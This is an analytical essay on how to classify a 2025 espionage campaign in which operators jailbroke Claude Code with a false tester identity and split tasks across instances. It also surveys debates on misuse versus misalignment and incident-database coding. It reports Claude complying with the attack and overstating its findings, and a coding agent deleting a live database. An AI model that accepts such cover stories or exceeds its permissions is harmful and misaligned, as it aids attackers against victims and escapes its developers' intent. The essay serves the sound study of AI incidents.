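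Before the October 2026 update, the introduction to MITRE's entry for the 2025 campaign described agents, a false identity and minimal human involvement, but the table below it had no row for orchestration. Its 26 rows listed techniques and sub-techniques, such as scanning for vulnerabilities, exploiting a public-facing application and reading passwords stored in files. One row recorded that the group had obtained access to an AI tool. Someone who read only the names of the techniques could have thought that a team of people did the work by hand.

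Security teams use these names to compare attacks and to check whether their defences cover a given method. An entry for orchestration would let them search for other campaigns run in a similar way. But its absence may not be a mistake, because the lead of a human hacking team also decides what to do next, and this is a way of organising techniques rather than another technique. Guru and colleagues seem to recognise the difference, since they propose new categories that cut across the existing ones. Anthropic is discussing possible changes with MITRE.

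MITRE has released two major versions of the catalogue since version 18. The April issue of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) announced version 19, which came out five weeks before the study. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Techniques: Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog* gives the text of several techniques added in version 19. "Query Public AI Services" covers attackers who use a chatbot to research their targets, and "Generate Content" covers fake documents, voices and videos, whether or not AI made them. Both are mainly about preparing an attack. MITRE nevertheless filed the records that Claude kept during the 2025 campaign under "Generate Content", which fits them only loosely because they included a list of stolen passwords.

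Version 20 followed on 13 October 2026. The October issue of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) describes new "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques" and a new entry for the AI-assisted intrusion into Mexican government systems. The main part of the catalogue, which covers company networks, grew from 222 techniques to 227. Rees's *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, a study guide, lists direct prompt injection, indirect prompt injection and "Anti-Automation Evasion" among the new ones. Direct prompt injection may cover how the operators persuaded Claude to help. None of the three appears to cover an agent that runs an attack from one stage to the next, and MITRE's summary of the release does not mention orchestration. There is therefore no clear sign that version 20 fills the gap Guru and colleagues identified.

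### Whether more autonomy means alignment failure

One might argue that a sufficiently autonomous attack is an alignment failure rather than misuse, however malicious its user. As a model does more by itself, the outcome depends more on its dispositions and less on its user's instructions, and harm that comes from a model's dispositions is an alignment failure.

The claim about dependence is plausible, because someone who sets a broad goal leaves the model many choices that someone asking for a single command would still have to make. But a model can use that freedom to do exactly what its user wants. In 2025 Claude decided which internal systems to explore and which records were valuable, and most of its choices served the espionage. Autonomy, meaning how much the user leaves to the model, is therefore not enough to show an alignment failure, which requires a gap between what the model does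 and what it was meant to do.

Claude can depart from Anthropic's intentions with hardly any autonomy. It does so in a single reply if it writes working malware for someone it should have refused, even if the user does everything else by hand.

A better version of the argument starts from the number of chances Claude had to stop. If a model has an independent 1 percent chance of refusing at each step, its chance of getting through *n* steps without refusing is 0.99ⁿ, or about 5 percent for 300 steps. A long attack with no refusals would therefore suggest that the model was very unlikely to refuse at any given step, while a single harmful answer would be much weaker evidence of this.

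The steps in the 2025 campaign were not independent, though. An instance of Claude that accepted the cover story at the start probably kept accepting it. Splitting the work could also keep warning signs from reaching the instances that needed them. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how often Claude refused, or whether the operators tried again when it did.

Even with those figures, the argument would support adding "alignment failure" to the description of the campaign rather than removing "misuse". We could learn something about Claude's dispositions from three hundred chances to refuse, but the operators' purpose would be no less malicious. Greater autonomy does not shift an incident from misuse to alignment failure, because an incident can belong fully to both categories. Some critics think the categories should be dropped altogether.

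### Removing the approval gates

If the operators had removed the approval step for the final theft of data and let Claude decide what to take, this would still be misuse, because they would still have wanted it to steal. The approval step may not have protected the victim much. In the database example, Claude downloaded the full results to a "local system" before the operator reviewed them. If that was one of the attackers' machines, the data had already left the victim's network. MITRE's entry describes it as a place for gathering data before removal. In that case, the operator could still have stopped the theft.

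Now suppose the operators had also let Claude use any stolen login it found. Claude might then use one to break into the network of one of the target's suppliers, which the operators had never considered entering. That break-in would also be misuse if the operators wanted whatever access Claude could get, as spies often do, but not if they had told Claude to stay inside the target's network.

If the operators had not had to approve the first break-in, Claude would have attacked as soon as it thought it had found a flaw. Its tendency to overstate findings would then have mattered more. For example, it might have crashed a server with an exploit that didn't work and alerted the target. The operators wanted to stay hidden, so they would not have intended the crash, although they would have been reckless to let an unreliable agent attack unchecked. The campaign would still have been misuse, but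 it would have included some harm that neither the operators nor Anthropic wanted.

Removing the gates would have saved the operators only a few minutes of work per stage, but it could have saved much more waiting. They seem to have worked office hours and taken weekends off, so a finding ready on Friday evening might have waited until Monday. Such delays give attackers a reason to remove gates once they trust their agents enough.

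The degree-of-responsibility formula gives the same result for the operators with or without the gates. Let G₁, G₂ and G₃ be the approvals for the break-in, the stolen logins and the final theft, and suppose that no other model was available. Then:

H = O ∧ G₁ ∧ G₂ ∧ G₃ ∧ C ∧ D ∧ V

The operators' malice (O) scores 1 here, as it did before we added the approvals. The approvals affect the operators' knowledge more. Without them, the operators would have known only that Claude was likely to attack something, rather than roughly which system it was about to attack.

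This is like releasing a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. The worm's author approves none of the individual infections and may never learn where most of them happened. The author is still responsible for them, having released a program designed to infect other people's computers.

If the operators had removed every human approval step, they would still have chosen the targets and the purpose. Even if they had let the AI choose the targets too, the campaign would still have been misuse. It would have stopped being misuse only if the operators had also had no malicious purpose.

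## Arguments for dropping the division into misuse and misalignment

The 2025 campaign was misuse and may also have been an alignment failure, so the usefulness of dividing the two is open to question. Critics have objected to the division on four main grounds. Some of them were addressing an older division between "misuse" and "accident", in which misalignment counts as a kind of accident.

### Structural causes

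In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars was in a fatal crash. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, although commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

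Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, use this crash to argue that the terms "misuse" and "accident" direct attention to the last step before a harm, either the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. Better vision software would not have removed the pressure on the engineers. Zwetsloot and Dafoe call such pressures structural and compare the problem to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow moving.

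The 2025 campaign plausibly had structural causes too. States compete for intelligence, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe warned that AI could increase the pressure on them to break into each other's networks pre-emptively. Developers compete to sell capable agents. Anthropic argued in its report that it should keep releasing models that people can misuse on this scale because the same abilities are crucial for defence. This argument assumes that sophisticated attacks will happen whatever Anthropic does. If so, a developer that withdrew its model would weaken defenders and hardly slow attackers.

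Shah and colleagues use a stricter test, calling a harm structural only if no change to one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would have prevented it. The campaign probably fails this test, because whoever commissioned it could have called it off. So competition may have made the campaign more likely without making "misuse" the wrong word. Zwetsloot and Dafoe could accept this, since they wanted analysts to add a structural perspective to the other two, not to drop them.

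### Risks that people accept knowingly

Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, objects more strongly to the pair. He was writing about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster. He argues that "accident" makes such a disaster sound unpredictable, while "misuse" makes it sound as if a villain wanted it. Krueger thinks it is more likely that people see the danger and accept some of it for a large personal benefit. He later clarified that he objects mainly to treating the two words as the only options.

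He has since co-written *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), a fuller version of the structural argument. It describes how incremental improvements in AI could weaken people's influence over the economy, culture and the state without a sudden takeover.

Several commenters on Krueger's post defended the distinction. Rohin Shah, first author on Google DeepMind's safety plan, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. To him, "structural" sounds more like an excuse than "accident" does, because it suggests that nobody in particular was in the wrong. Krueger conceded that this was a good point, but worried that the word "accident" would make people think developers only had to be more careful, and overlook the incentives against caution. Steven Byrnes wanted a way to talk about disasters that nobody intended, because newcomers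 tend to assume that warnings about AI concern people who want a catastrophe, but he agreed that accident and misuse make a poor dichotomy.

Krueger's point applies to Anthropic's part in the campaign. By August 2025 the company had publicly described a criminal who used Claude Code for extortion, so it knew that people could use the agent to break into networks. It kept the service running and tried to reduce the risk. Anthropic did not want the thefts that followed, but they were foreseeable. Whether accepting a known risk is negligent depends on the benefits and the precautions. But "misuse" describes only what the operators did, and someone who looks no further won't ask whether Anthropic accepted too much risk.

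### Whose values the outcome expresses

Grace imagines a man called Bob whose business will struggle unless he buys an AI system to plan its strategy. Many companies are buying such systems, which slowly gather resources and influence. Their only real goal is for certain businesses to succeed in name. Bob suspects that the systems will control everything in a few hundred years, but he buys one anyway. The systems eventually spend all the resources in the universe on thriving 21st-century businesses.

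The outcome looks like misalignment because the AI systems got what they valued. It also looks like misuse because Bob chose it more or less knowingly, and lawmakers may have made a mistake by leaving the choice to him. Grace concludes that the outcome needed both Bob's choice and the systems' strange values, so it makes little sense to ask whose values produced it.

The 2025 campaign is easier to classify because the thefts served the operators' aims, and nobody has produced evidence that Claude had any goal in them beyond completing its tasks. Grace's difficulty would arise if Claude had kept its hidden account in a victim's database for some purpose of its own.

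### Ngo's argument, tested on the campaign

The most radical proposal is to stop using the distinction at all. Ngo (2024), in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on research he had done at OpenAI, made it about eleven months before Anthropic detected the campaign. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. As AI systems become agents, misusing one will mostly mean telling it to go off and do something by itself.
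2. After that instruction, a misused agent and a misaligned one will look much the same.
3. Technical work to prevent misuse overlaps heavily with technical work to prevent misalignment.
4. For governance, it matters more which actors are involved than whether a human or an AI is in charge.

Therefore, neither technical work nor governance needs the distinction.

The campaign largely matched Ngo's expectations of agents, since Claude took most of the steps once an operator had started it. But the operators did somewhat more than start Claude, because they also had to approve its work at certain points before it could continue.

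Whether misuse and misalignment look the same depends on the evidence an observer has. A victim's logs could show the same scans and stolen logins whether a spy had ordered the attack or an agent had strayed from a legitimate test. Anthropic also had evidence that the users had lied about who they worked for, that many accounts were working on parts of the same attack, and that a network disguised the users' location. An agent that strayed while working for an honest user would leave none of these signs. Ngo allows that the "very first bit" differs but suggests that it may not be the main thing to focus on. In the 2025 campaign, the first bit included the cover story, which explains much of why Claude helped.

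Ngo supports his claim about technical work with several comparisons. Developers need to monitor both what AI systems do and what users ask of them, and they can use many of the same tools for both. Detecting a model that might suddenly turn to goals of its own is similar to detecting a backdoor, a hidden trigger that someone has planted to change a model's behaviour. A secret message from one AI that gets another to misbehave is similar to a jailbreak, except that a jailbreak usually comes from a human. Shah and colleagues' plan partly supports him by listing monitoring and limits on access as measures against both misuse and misalignment. Anthropic's monitoring detected the campaign because of its sustained activity, and might also have detected an agent that attacked at that pace without orders.

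Other safeguards overlap much less. Banning an account stops a malicious user, at least for a while, but does nothing about a model that goes too far for an honest one. For *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 96 reported AI-agent incidents on isolated systems and ran current models in them. Of the 72 incidents that had caused real-world harm, 62 involved no attacker. In those 62, the agent was carrying out its task and missed an ordinary hazard, such as software tests that used a live database. Defences against prompt injection missed these cases because they are designed to detect planted instructions. Another defence asked the user to confirm an action, and the five models tested with it caused no harm. But it would have been useless against the 2025 campaign, because the users giving approval were the attackers.

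Ngo's main governance example is biological weapons. The common worry that terrorists will build them with openly available AI is a reason to restrict it. But states have probably built the worst of these weapons and will have AI whatever the rules are, so open models might do more for defence than for attack. Similarly, a misaligned AI on a server in the Bahamas is a different problem from one that a major military has deployed widely.

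This is a good reason to ask who the actors are. A state-sponsored group can probably replace a model more easily than a lone extortionist can. But it still matters whether a human is in charge, because a government that blames Chinese spies for a theft can protest to Beijing or charge the people responsible, and neither response makes sense if an agent attacked without orders.

Ngo would instead use the term "misaligned coalition" for a group of humans and AIs trying to seize power illegitimately, and would usually leave open who leads it. The operators and Claude would make an odd coalition, since the operators had lied to Claude about what they were doing together. Ngo's argument works best for network defenders, who have to stop an intruder whoever sent it. It works less well for developers, who have to decide whether to ban a user, retrain a model or do both.

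### What the distinction is good for

Intentions help predict what happens after a safeguard works. In Anthropic's replays, an explicit prohibition stopped Claude Opus 4.7, whereas GTG-20006's spies had their malware rewritten until security products failed to detect it. A model that has misread its permissions may only need clearer instructions, but a person who wants the secrets will look for another way in.

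But an AI that was trying to cause harm could adapt as well, so adaptation doesn't quite separate humans from AI systems. Shah and colleagues' short description of misalignment is that "the AI is an adversary". The argument instead supports separating cases with an adversary from cases without one. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) starts with roughly this distinction, separating cases by whether the agent's operator was malicious. It then sorts unintended failures by their source and attacks by their target.

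The division also helps organisations decide who does what. The Anthropic team that reported the campaign specialises in misuse. Shah and colleagues want to counter misuse by finding out which models have dangerous abilities and keeping those abilities from bad actors, and to counter misalignment through better oversight during training and controls that treat the AI as an untrusted insider. The drawback is that separate teams can leave part of a jailbreak unexamined, with one team banning the accounts and neither investigating why the model believed such an implausible story.

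Merging the categories could also hide the problem of misalignment. Policymakers have begun to address misuse but are less aware of misalignment, according to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS.

A stronger defence comes from the trade-off that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe between alignment and misuse. In their account, an AI system perfectly aligned with the group whose goals it should share could harm everyone outside that group on its behalf. If the group includes everyone whose interests matter morally, nobody is left outside it, so alignment does not by definition increase the risk of misuse. Whether it does in practice depends on how developers align the system.

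Developers commonly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty make a model more useful to all its users, including malicious ones. Harmlessness training is meant to prevent malicious use, but jailbreaks often get past it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung worry about a system aligned enough to carry out people's plans but not robust enough to resist malicious ones, and Claude was in much this position in 2025.

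The two risks need separate counts, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests with honest users, in which its model exceeds its permissions 10 times, and 1,000 with malicious users, in which it completes a theft twice. After more training in following instructions, the figures are 4 and 5. Total harmful results have fallen from 12 to 9, but thefts have more than doubled. The developer could avoid the words "misuse" and "misalignment", but it would still need to know whose wishes the model had followed.

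Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call their conclusion speculative. They think some measures, including independent risk assessments and customer identity checks, would reduce the risks of both misuse and misalignment. They also agree with Zwetsloot and Dafoe that the usual division neglects structural risks.

### Three repairs

One alternative to the division is a scale from harm that a person directs to harm that an AI system chooses. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested three points on such a scale. Participants read about an AI system that hacked bank accounts, then rated from 0 to 100 how much the AI and its user had caused the losses.

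| Version of the story | AI's average rating | User's average rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user tells the AI to make money by hacking | 62.2 | 82.0 |
| The user asks for money and the AI decides to hack | 79.5 | 50.9 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 78.1 | 48.0 |

The ratings shifted when the AI chose the method but did not change significantly when it also chose the goal, which looks more like a step than a gradual scale. The campaign is hard to place on either side of that step because the operators wanted a crime, as in the first story, while Claude chose many of the methods, as in the second. The experiment can't separate the effect of what the user wanted from the effect of who chose the method, because the user who left the method to the AI had also asked for nothing illegal.

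A single scale would also put an event that is clearly both misuse and an alignment failure in the middle, as if it were half of each. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) avoids this by measuring outcomes instead, with one axis for an event's severity and another for how hard it is to interrupt. That could help officials rank emergencies, but a theft by spies and a theft by a stray AI agent could receive the same ratings.

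Another repair is to classify incidents by the point at which someone could have intervened. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) already gives this as its reason for sorting risks by who is responsible, although it admits that misuse can lead to misalignment. Wang and colleagues' method comes closer to testing for intervention points directly. They compare how often a model causes harm with a suspected hazard present and with it removed:

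τ = Pr[harm | do(hazard)] − Pr[harm | do(no hazard)]

Here "do" means that the experimenter sets the condition rather than just observing it. In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database. Wang and colleagues recreated the incident in two versions, one in which software tests shared the live database and one in which they used a temporary database. Current models wiped the live data in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 with the temporary one, so the shared database is a good place to intervene.

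One could test the effect of the cover story from the 2025 campaign in the same way, by giving Claude the same tasks with and without it. But the operators would probably have answered a refusal with a better story, whereas nobody at Replit was trying to get the database deleted. An experiment that leaves out the operators' next attempt would exaggerate the benefit of the fix. Anyone using this repair therefore still has to ask whether someone intended the harm.

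The remaining option is to keep both terms and let them overlap. Shah and colleagues let their areas of risk overlap and suggest combining remedies from every area that applies. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, similarly records whether an incident was misuse separately from where the harm first arose.

Letting the labels overlap can make them too easy to apply. Almost every successful jailbreak gets past some training, so if that were enough for an alignment failure, nearly all misuse through jailbreaks would count as both. "Alignment failure" is more informative if people reserve it for cases where the evidence points to a weak disposition to refuse, and not just to a convincing lie. With that restriction, overlapping labels suit the 2025 campaign better than a scale or a list of intervention points. The evidence already supports "misuse", and if Anthropic published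 the prompts or ran the right tests, others could add "alignment failure" or rule it out without withdrawing "misuse".

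## How incident databases would code the campaign

Measuring how common misuse is, or whether model failures are becoming more frequent, requires counting labeled incidents. To label an incident, a coder (a person or a language model) reads the reports on it and picks categories from an incident taxonomy, the fixed list that a database uses for every case. The 2025 campaign is hard to code because the operators' malice and Claude's compliance both contributed to the thefts, and some taxonomies allow only one main cause.

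### The existing entry

The AI Incident Database, a non-profit public catalogue of events in which AI systems did harm or nearly did, lists the campaign as *Incident 1263*. The entry collects 34 reports, most of them news articles. As of August 2026, software had chosen all of its labels from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology project that collects and sorts descriptions of AI risks.

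| Field | Label |
| --- | --- |
| Risk domain | Malicious actors and misuse |
| Risk subdomain | 4.1 Disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale |
| Entity | Human |
| Intent | Intentional |
| Timing | Post-deployment |

These labels classify the campaign as misuse. The entry's description mentions that the group allegedly jailbroke Claude Code, but no label records the jailbreak, so someone who only counts labels would not know that a model's safeguards had failed.

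Subdomain 4.1 is a surprising choice, because the taxonomy has another subdomain, 4.2, for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page defines 4.1 as including "malicious surveillance", and spying is a kind of surveillance. But the definition also requires the aim of manipulating politics, opinion or behaviour, and Anthropic reported no such aim. Subdomain 4.2 is an imperfect fit too, since its definition mentions using AI to develop cyber weapons and Claude mostly ran existing tools. But Claude also wrote code to exploit the flaws it found, so 4.2 seems the better choice.

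One such choice can noticeably change the statistics. The same page lists 283 incidents of malicious use, with 84 in subdomain 4.1 and 193 in 4.3, which covers fraud and scams. The remaining six are in 4.2, so adding one campaign there would increase that subdomain's count by a sixth.

The database also records each party's role. It lists Anthropic as the developer, and the AI Incident Database's *GTG-1002* page lists the group as a "deployer". Hoffmann uses this word differently. In her example, OpenAI both develops and deploys ChatGPT, and the people who chat with it are users. By analogy, Anthropic deployed Claude Code and the operators used it. The operators could be called deployers because they built Claude Code into their own framework and deployed that, but this puts attackers who lied to get a model's help in the same category as a hospital that installs a faulty diagnostic system.

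The entry gives three names for the deployer, apparently all for the same group, so someone counting names would find three deployers. It uses the date of Anthropic's announcement, not the date of the campaign. This single entry covers about 30 targets, and a related entry combines extortion, North Korean job schemes and ransomware sales, which Anthropic had reported together. The number of incidents in the database therefore depends partly on how companies and journalists group them in their reports.

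### Human or AI

The last three labels in the table come from the MIT causal taxonomy, which has three fields. "Entity" is the main cause of the risk, and can be AI, human or other. "Intent" is intentional if the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal, and unintentional if it was unexpected. "Timing" is before or after deployment. Intent and timing also have an "other" value for unclear cases.

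The coder's hardest choice is the entity. The definition of "Human" includes improper use of AI systems, which describes what the operators did, but "AI" covers risks that arise from "decisions or actions made by the AI system itself", which describes much of what Claude did inside the networks. A cautious coder could choose "Other", which includes ambiguous cases.

If a coder has to pick one, "Human" is the most defensible, because the operators wanted the thefts and started the attacks, even though Claude carried out a large share of the steps. But the database does not seem to apply a general rule that intended harm has a human cause. Its page on the MIT taxonomy covers 988 incidents, of which 699 have AI as the entity, 281 have a human and 8 have "other". It labels 416 of the incidents as intentional. Only 289 incidents have an entity other than AI, so at least 127 of the intentional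 ones are labelled as caused by AI.

Some of those labels may be right, for example if someone built a system to do harm and it then acted on its own. Still, a coder who labelled the campaign "AI" and "Intentional" would have plenty of precedent.

The definitions also refer to how a source presents the risk, so a coder does not have to establish what caused it. Almost everything in the 34 reports traces back to Anthropic, which presented the campaign as misuse. The label "Human" therefore partly reflects Anthropic's framing and is not independent evidence that the framing is right.

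"Intentional" is an easier choice, but the definition does not specify whose goal counts. The thefts were an expected result of the operators' plan, but Anthropic did not want them. Most people would go by the operators' goal, since the operators were trying to bring the thefts about. But a coder who chose Claude as the entity would naturally ask about Claude's intent, which the published evidence can't settle.

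Coders would have to make a judgment even about timing. The thefts happened after Anthropic had released Claude, but the definition of "pre-deployment" includes vulnerabilities that arise during development. If Claude's training left it too ready to believe people who claimed to be testers, that weakness existed before release. Of the 988 incidents, 958 are coded as post-deployment, which suggests that coders go by when the harm happened.

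The campaign could also go in three of the taxonomy's seven risk domains. One is malicious use. Another, privacy and security, has a subdomain for weaknesses that attackers can exploit to make an AI system behave unsafely, which would cover the jailbreak. The third, AI system failures, has a subdomain for systems that act against human goals or values, "especially the goals of designers or users". Claude acted against its designers' goals but in line with its users' goals, so half of this definition fits.

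### Technical failures, mechanisms and contributing factors

Other taxonomies would highlight different parts of the campaign. The Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) taxonomy is for working out the technical causes of an incident. According to the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, a coder records what the AI system was for, what technology it used and what technical failure led to the harm. The coder marks each label "known" if it almost certainly applies or "potential" if it probably does, and can also attach passages from the reports and explain the choice.

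These marks let a coder record the uncertainty about why Claude complied. The transformer, the type of neural network behind most large language models, could be marked as a known technology. The taxonomy's failure label "Generalization Failure" could describe refusal training that worked on open requests but not on disguised ones. That label would warrant only "potential", because Anthropic has not published the evidence needed to confirm it. The system's goal depends on whose purpose the coder considers, because Anthropic offered Claude Code for writing software and the operators used it to break into networks.

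The campaign's entry has no GMF labels. If it did, someone who saw only those labels could take the campaign for a technical fault, because GMF has no separate field for a user's malice. Someone who saw only the MIT labels could take it for plain misuse.

Hoffmann's six mechanisms of harm come closer to covering both. She counts harm by design, misuse and attacks on AI systems as intentional. The unintentional mechanisms are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and integration harm, in which a system works as intended but does damage because of where it is deployed. An incident can have several mechanisms, and the campaign would get two, misuse for the thefts and an attack on an AI system for the jailbreak.

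It is less clear whether Claude's compliance was also an AI failure. Hoffmann defines these failures broadly, as errors, malfunctions, worsening performance or biased output, but adds that the developer, deployer and user generally do not expect them. The operators had worked to make Claude comply. A coder might therefore leave out "AI failure", and then no label would show whether Claude had been cleverly deceived or had ignored obvious warning signs.

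Failures of human oversight don't fit well either. In Hoffmann's examples, people who are supposed to catch a system's mistakes fail to do so, as when reviewers accepted the results of a voice-recognition system that flagged thousands of immigrants for cheating in an English test. The operators who reviewed Claude's work approved the thefts because they wanted them.

The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* proposes a common reporting form with 29 criteria. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) explains how the form records causes. Reporters say whether there was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and can choose more specific categories such as intentional misuse, human error and overreliance on AI. They can also describe failures in the data, the model or the wider system.

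The OECD's form would let a reporter record both the operators' misuse and a failure in the model. Deciding whether Claude was a direct cause is harder. Claude ran the commands that extracted the data, so it was a direct cause in the sense of being close to the harm. But "direct cause" can also mean whoever is chiefly responsible, and in that sense the operators were the direct cause and Claude's compliance was a contributing factor.

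The table below gives a plausible coding of the campaign under each scheme.

| Scheme | Plausible coding | Where the coder must choose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MIT causal taxonomy | Human, intentional, post-deployment | Whether the operators or Claude were the main cause, and whose goal decides intent |
| MIT risk domains | Malicious actors and misuse, subdomain 4.2 (cyberattacks) | Between cyberattack and surveillance, and whether a security or system-failure domain fits better |
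| GMF | Known technology: transformer. Potential failure: generalization failure | Whose purpose is the system's goal, and how certain the failure is |
| CSET mechanisms | Misuse and an attack on an AI system | Whether Claude's compliance was also an AI failure |
| OECD criteria | Intentional misuse, with a failure in the model | Whether Claude was a direct cause or a contributing factor |

Every row except GMF's has a place to record the operators' malice. Claude's part is more likely to go unrecorded, because the MIT causal taxonomy allows only one entity as the cause and Hoffmann's definition of an AI failure doesn't fit a successful jailbreak well.

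### How reliable the labels are

A language model now codes the incidents for MIT's taxonomy. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) described an early version of the method, which used the then-latest version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. The model first summarised the reports, identified the harms and assigned the risk labels. In a second request, it rated each harm's severity from the structured information alone, because commentary in the original reports had led to errors. The tool also stored a short justification for each decision so that people could investigate mistakes.

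Mylius checked some of the results and estimated that the tool's severity rating was one or two points away from a human's for about 20 percent of incidents. This estimate doesn't measure how often the tool gets the cause wrong.

The MIT AI Risk Repository has since stated that the tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two independent experts agree with each other. Its page gives no figure and refers to a forthcoming article. The comparison is hard to interpret without a figure, because two experts might often disagree about a case like the 2025 campaign.

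An overall figure could also be misleading. About 97 percent of the incidents on the AI Incident Database's page are post-deployment. If two coders gave that label to a random 97 percent of incidents and "pre-deployment" to the rest, they would agree about 94 percent of the time without reading anything:

0.97² + 0.03² ≈ 0.94

Two coders guessing at random would agree only half the time on a question with two equally common answers. The useful figure would therefore be how often coders agree on entity and intent, preferably for incidents with mixed causes.

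Coders can also agree on a label that leaves out something important. If they all followed the rules and labeled the campaign "Human", the database would not record that Claude's safeguards had failed.

Using Claude to code incidents could also bias the labels. If the tool still used an Anthropic model when it labelled the campaign, that model classified an incident in which another Anthropic model had done most of the technical work. The entry does not name the model used for labelling, and there is no evidence that it favoured Anthropic. Researchers could easily check for bias by having models from several developers label the same incidents and comparing how often each chose "AI" as the entity.

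### What "about half" means

The MIT AI Risk Repository reports that about half of the incidents in the AI Incident Database were intentional. An earlier version of its *AI Incident Tracker* put the share at 51 percent, while the counts on the database's own page give 42 percent (416 of 988). These figures probably cover different sets of incidents, since the earlier tracker contained 426 incidents of malicious use and the database's page lists 283. The repository also found that the intentional share had risen every year since 2021, so a more recent set would tend to have a higher share.

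Hoffmann randomly sampled 200 incidents from the same database and found that most involved unintentional mechanisms. She linked 89 to AI failures. Her sample may have differed from MIT's set, but she also treated unclear cases as unintentional, which would have lowered the intentional share.

The "about half" figure covers all intentional harm, which includes harm by design as well as misuse. In 48 of the 200 incidents, Hoffmann could not tell whether someone had misused an ordinary model or built one to cause harm. The 2025 campaign is easier to classify in this respect, because Anthropic identified the model and opposed its use.

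All of these figures describe reported incidents. Hoffmann warns that the database relies on journalism and so contains too many attention-grabbing cases. A foreign state's AI-run spying campaign got 34 reports, but an agent that quietly damages one company's files may get none.

### How the rule changes the count

An invented example shows how much the statistics depend on the coding rule. Suppose a database has 100 incidents whose facts nobody disputes, of which 40 involve only misuse, 20 involve only a model failure, and 40 involve both.

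| Coding rule | Misuse | Model failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One label, and malicious intent decides | 80 | 20 |
| One label, and the model's failure decides | 40 | 60 |
| Several labels allowed | 80 | 60 |

Under the first rule, misuse is four times as common as model failure, and a government might conclude that it should focus on catching malicious users. Under the second, model failure is the larger problem, and better training looks more urgent. The third rule produces 140 labels for 100 incidents, but readers can calculate that 40 incidents have both labels (80 + 60 − 100).

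If the database has no rule for mixed cases and coders split them evenly, the result is 60 to 40. Readers can't tell from those figures how many incidents involved misuse or how many involved a model failure.

Single labels can also hide a trend. Suppose that jailbreaks become more common and the next year brings 80 mixed incidents instead of 40, with the other two groups unchanged. If coders classify mixed incidents by intent, recorded misuse rises from 80 to 120 and recorded model failure stays at 20, even though the number of incidents in which a model failed has risen from 60 to 100. If they classify them by the model's failure, recorded misuse stays at 40, even though the number of incidents involving misuse has risen from 80 to 120.

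Changing the coder could create a false trend. If one language model classified incidents by the attacker's intent and its replacement classified them by the failure of the AI used in the attack, recorded misuse could fall from 80 cases to 40 for the same set of incidents. Anyone who replaces the coder therefore needs to recode the old incidents.

### One label or several

Sidhu and colleagues argue that having several taxonomies is useful because some classify why an incident happened and others classify what harm it did. By contrast, they say that differences between countries' definitions of an AI incident cause trouble, because the definition determines what companies must report. The AI Incident Database hosts several taxonomies on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. Nobody has applied any of them to the whole database.

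This supports having several taxonomies, but it doesn't settle whether each one should allow several answers to the same question. Sidhu and colleagues leave open whether a taxonomy's categories can cover every case without overlapping and still be specific enough to be informative. That seems impossible for the causes of the 2025 campaign. If "misuse" and "model failure" were separate categories, coders would have to split the event or ignore part of it, and a broader category that covered both would be too vague to be useful.

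A single label still has advantages. Category totals add up to the number of incidents, charts are easy to read, and the coder has to decide what mattered most. A coder who can choose several labels can tick every box to be safe.

Sidhu and colleagues propose a reporting template that lists suspected contributing factors and asks reporters to select all that apply. For the 2025 campaign, a reporter could tick "user behaviour" for the operators, "model issue" for Claude's compliance, "system issue" for the late detection and "external factors" for the flaws in the targets' networks. These ticks would cover all four contributions, but they would not show that the operators' part is well established while the reason for Claude's compliance is not. The template lets reporters mark dates and numbers of victims as known, estimated or unknown, but does not let them do the same for each cause.

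GMF's "known" and "potential" marks could fill this gap by letting a coder record misuse as known and a weak disposition to refuse as potential. GMF's design also encourages coders to support each label with a passage from the reports. Requiring this would make it harder to apply every label.

Multiple labels are better for incidents like this one, mainly because analysts can easily reduce them to a single label later. Anyone who wants totals that add up to 100 can apply a stated rule to the full records, but nobody can recover the 40 mixed incidents from a table that shows only 80 cases of misuse and 20 model failures. Multiple labels still don't show how the causes were connected. Showing that the cover story helped produce Claude's compliance, for example, requires tracing the causal chain.

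## Methods that record several causes for one incident

Air accident investigators have a method for finding the human causes of a crash and tracing how one cause led to another. Shappell and Wiegmann (2000) described it in *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, and it is usually called HFACS. Human error had played a part in 70 to 80 percent of aviation accidents, but they complained that most accident databases were not based on any theory of error. That made it hard to work out how to prevent future accidents.

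HFACS sorts causes into four levels. Unsafe acts are what the crew did wrong, and preconditions are the circumstances they did it in. The two higher levels are unsafe supervision, such as a manager planning an unsuitable flight, and organisational influences, such as the airline's procedures. The scheme draws on the psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, in which every layer of an organisation has holes and an accident happens when the holes line up. Shappell's 2005 slides, *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, also show a layer of failed or absent defences.

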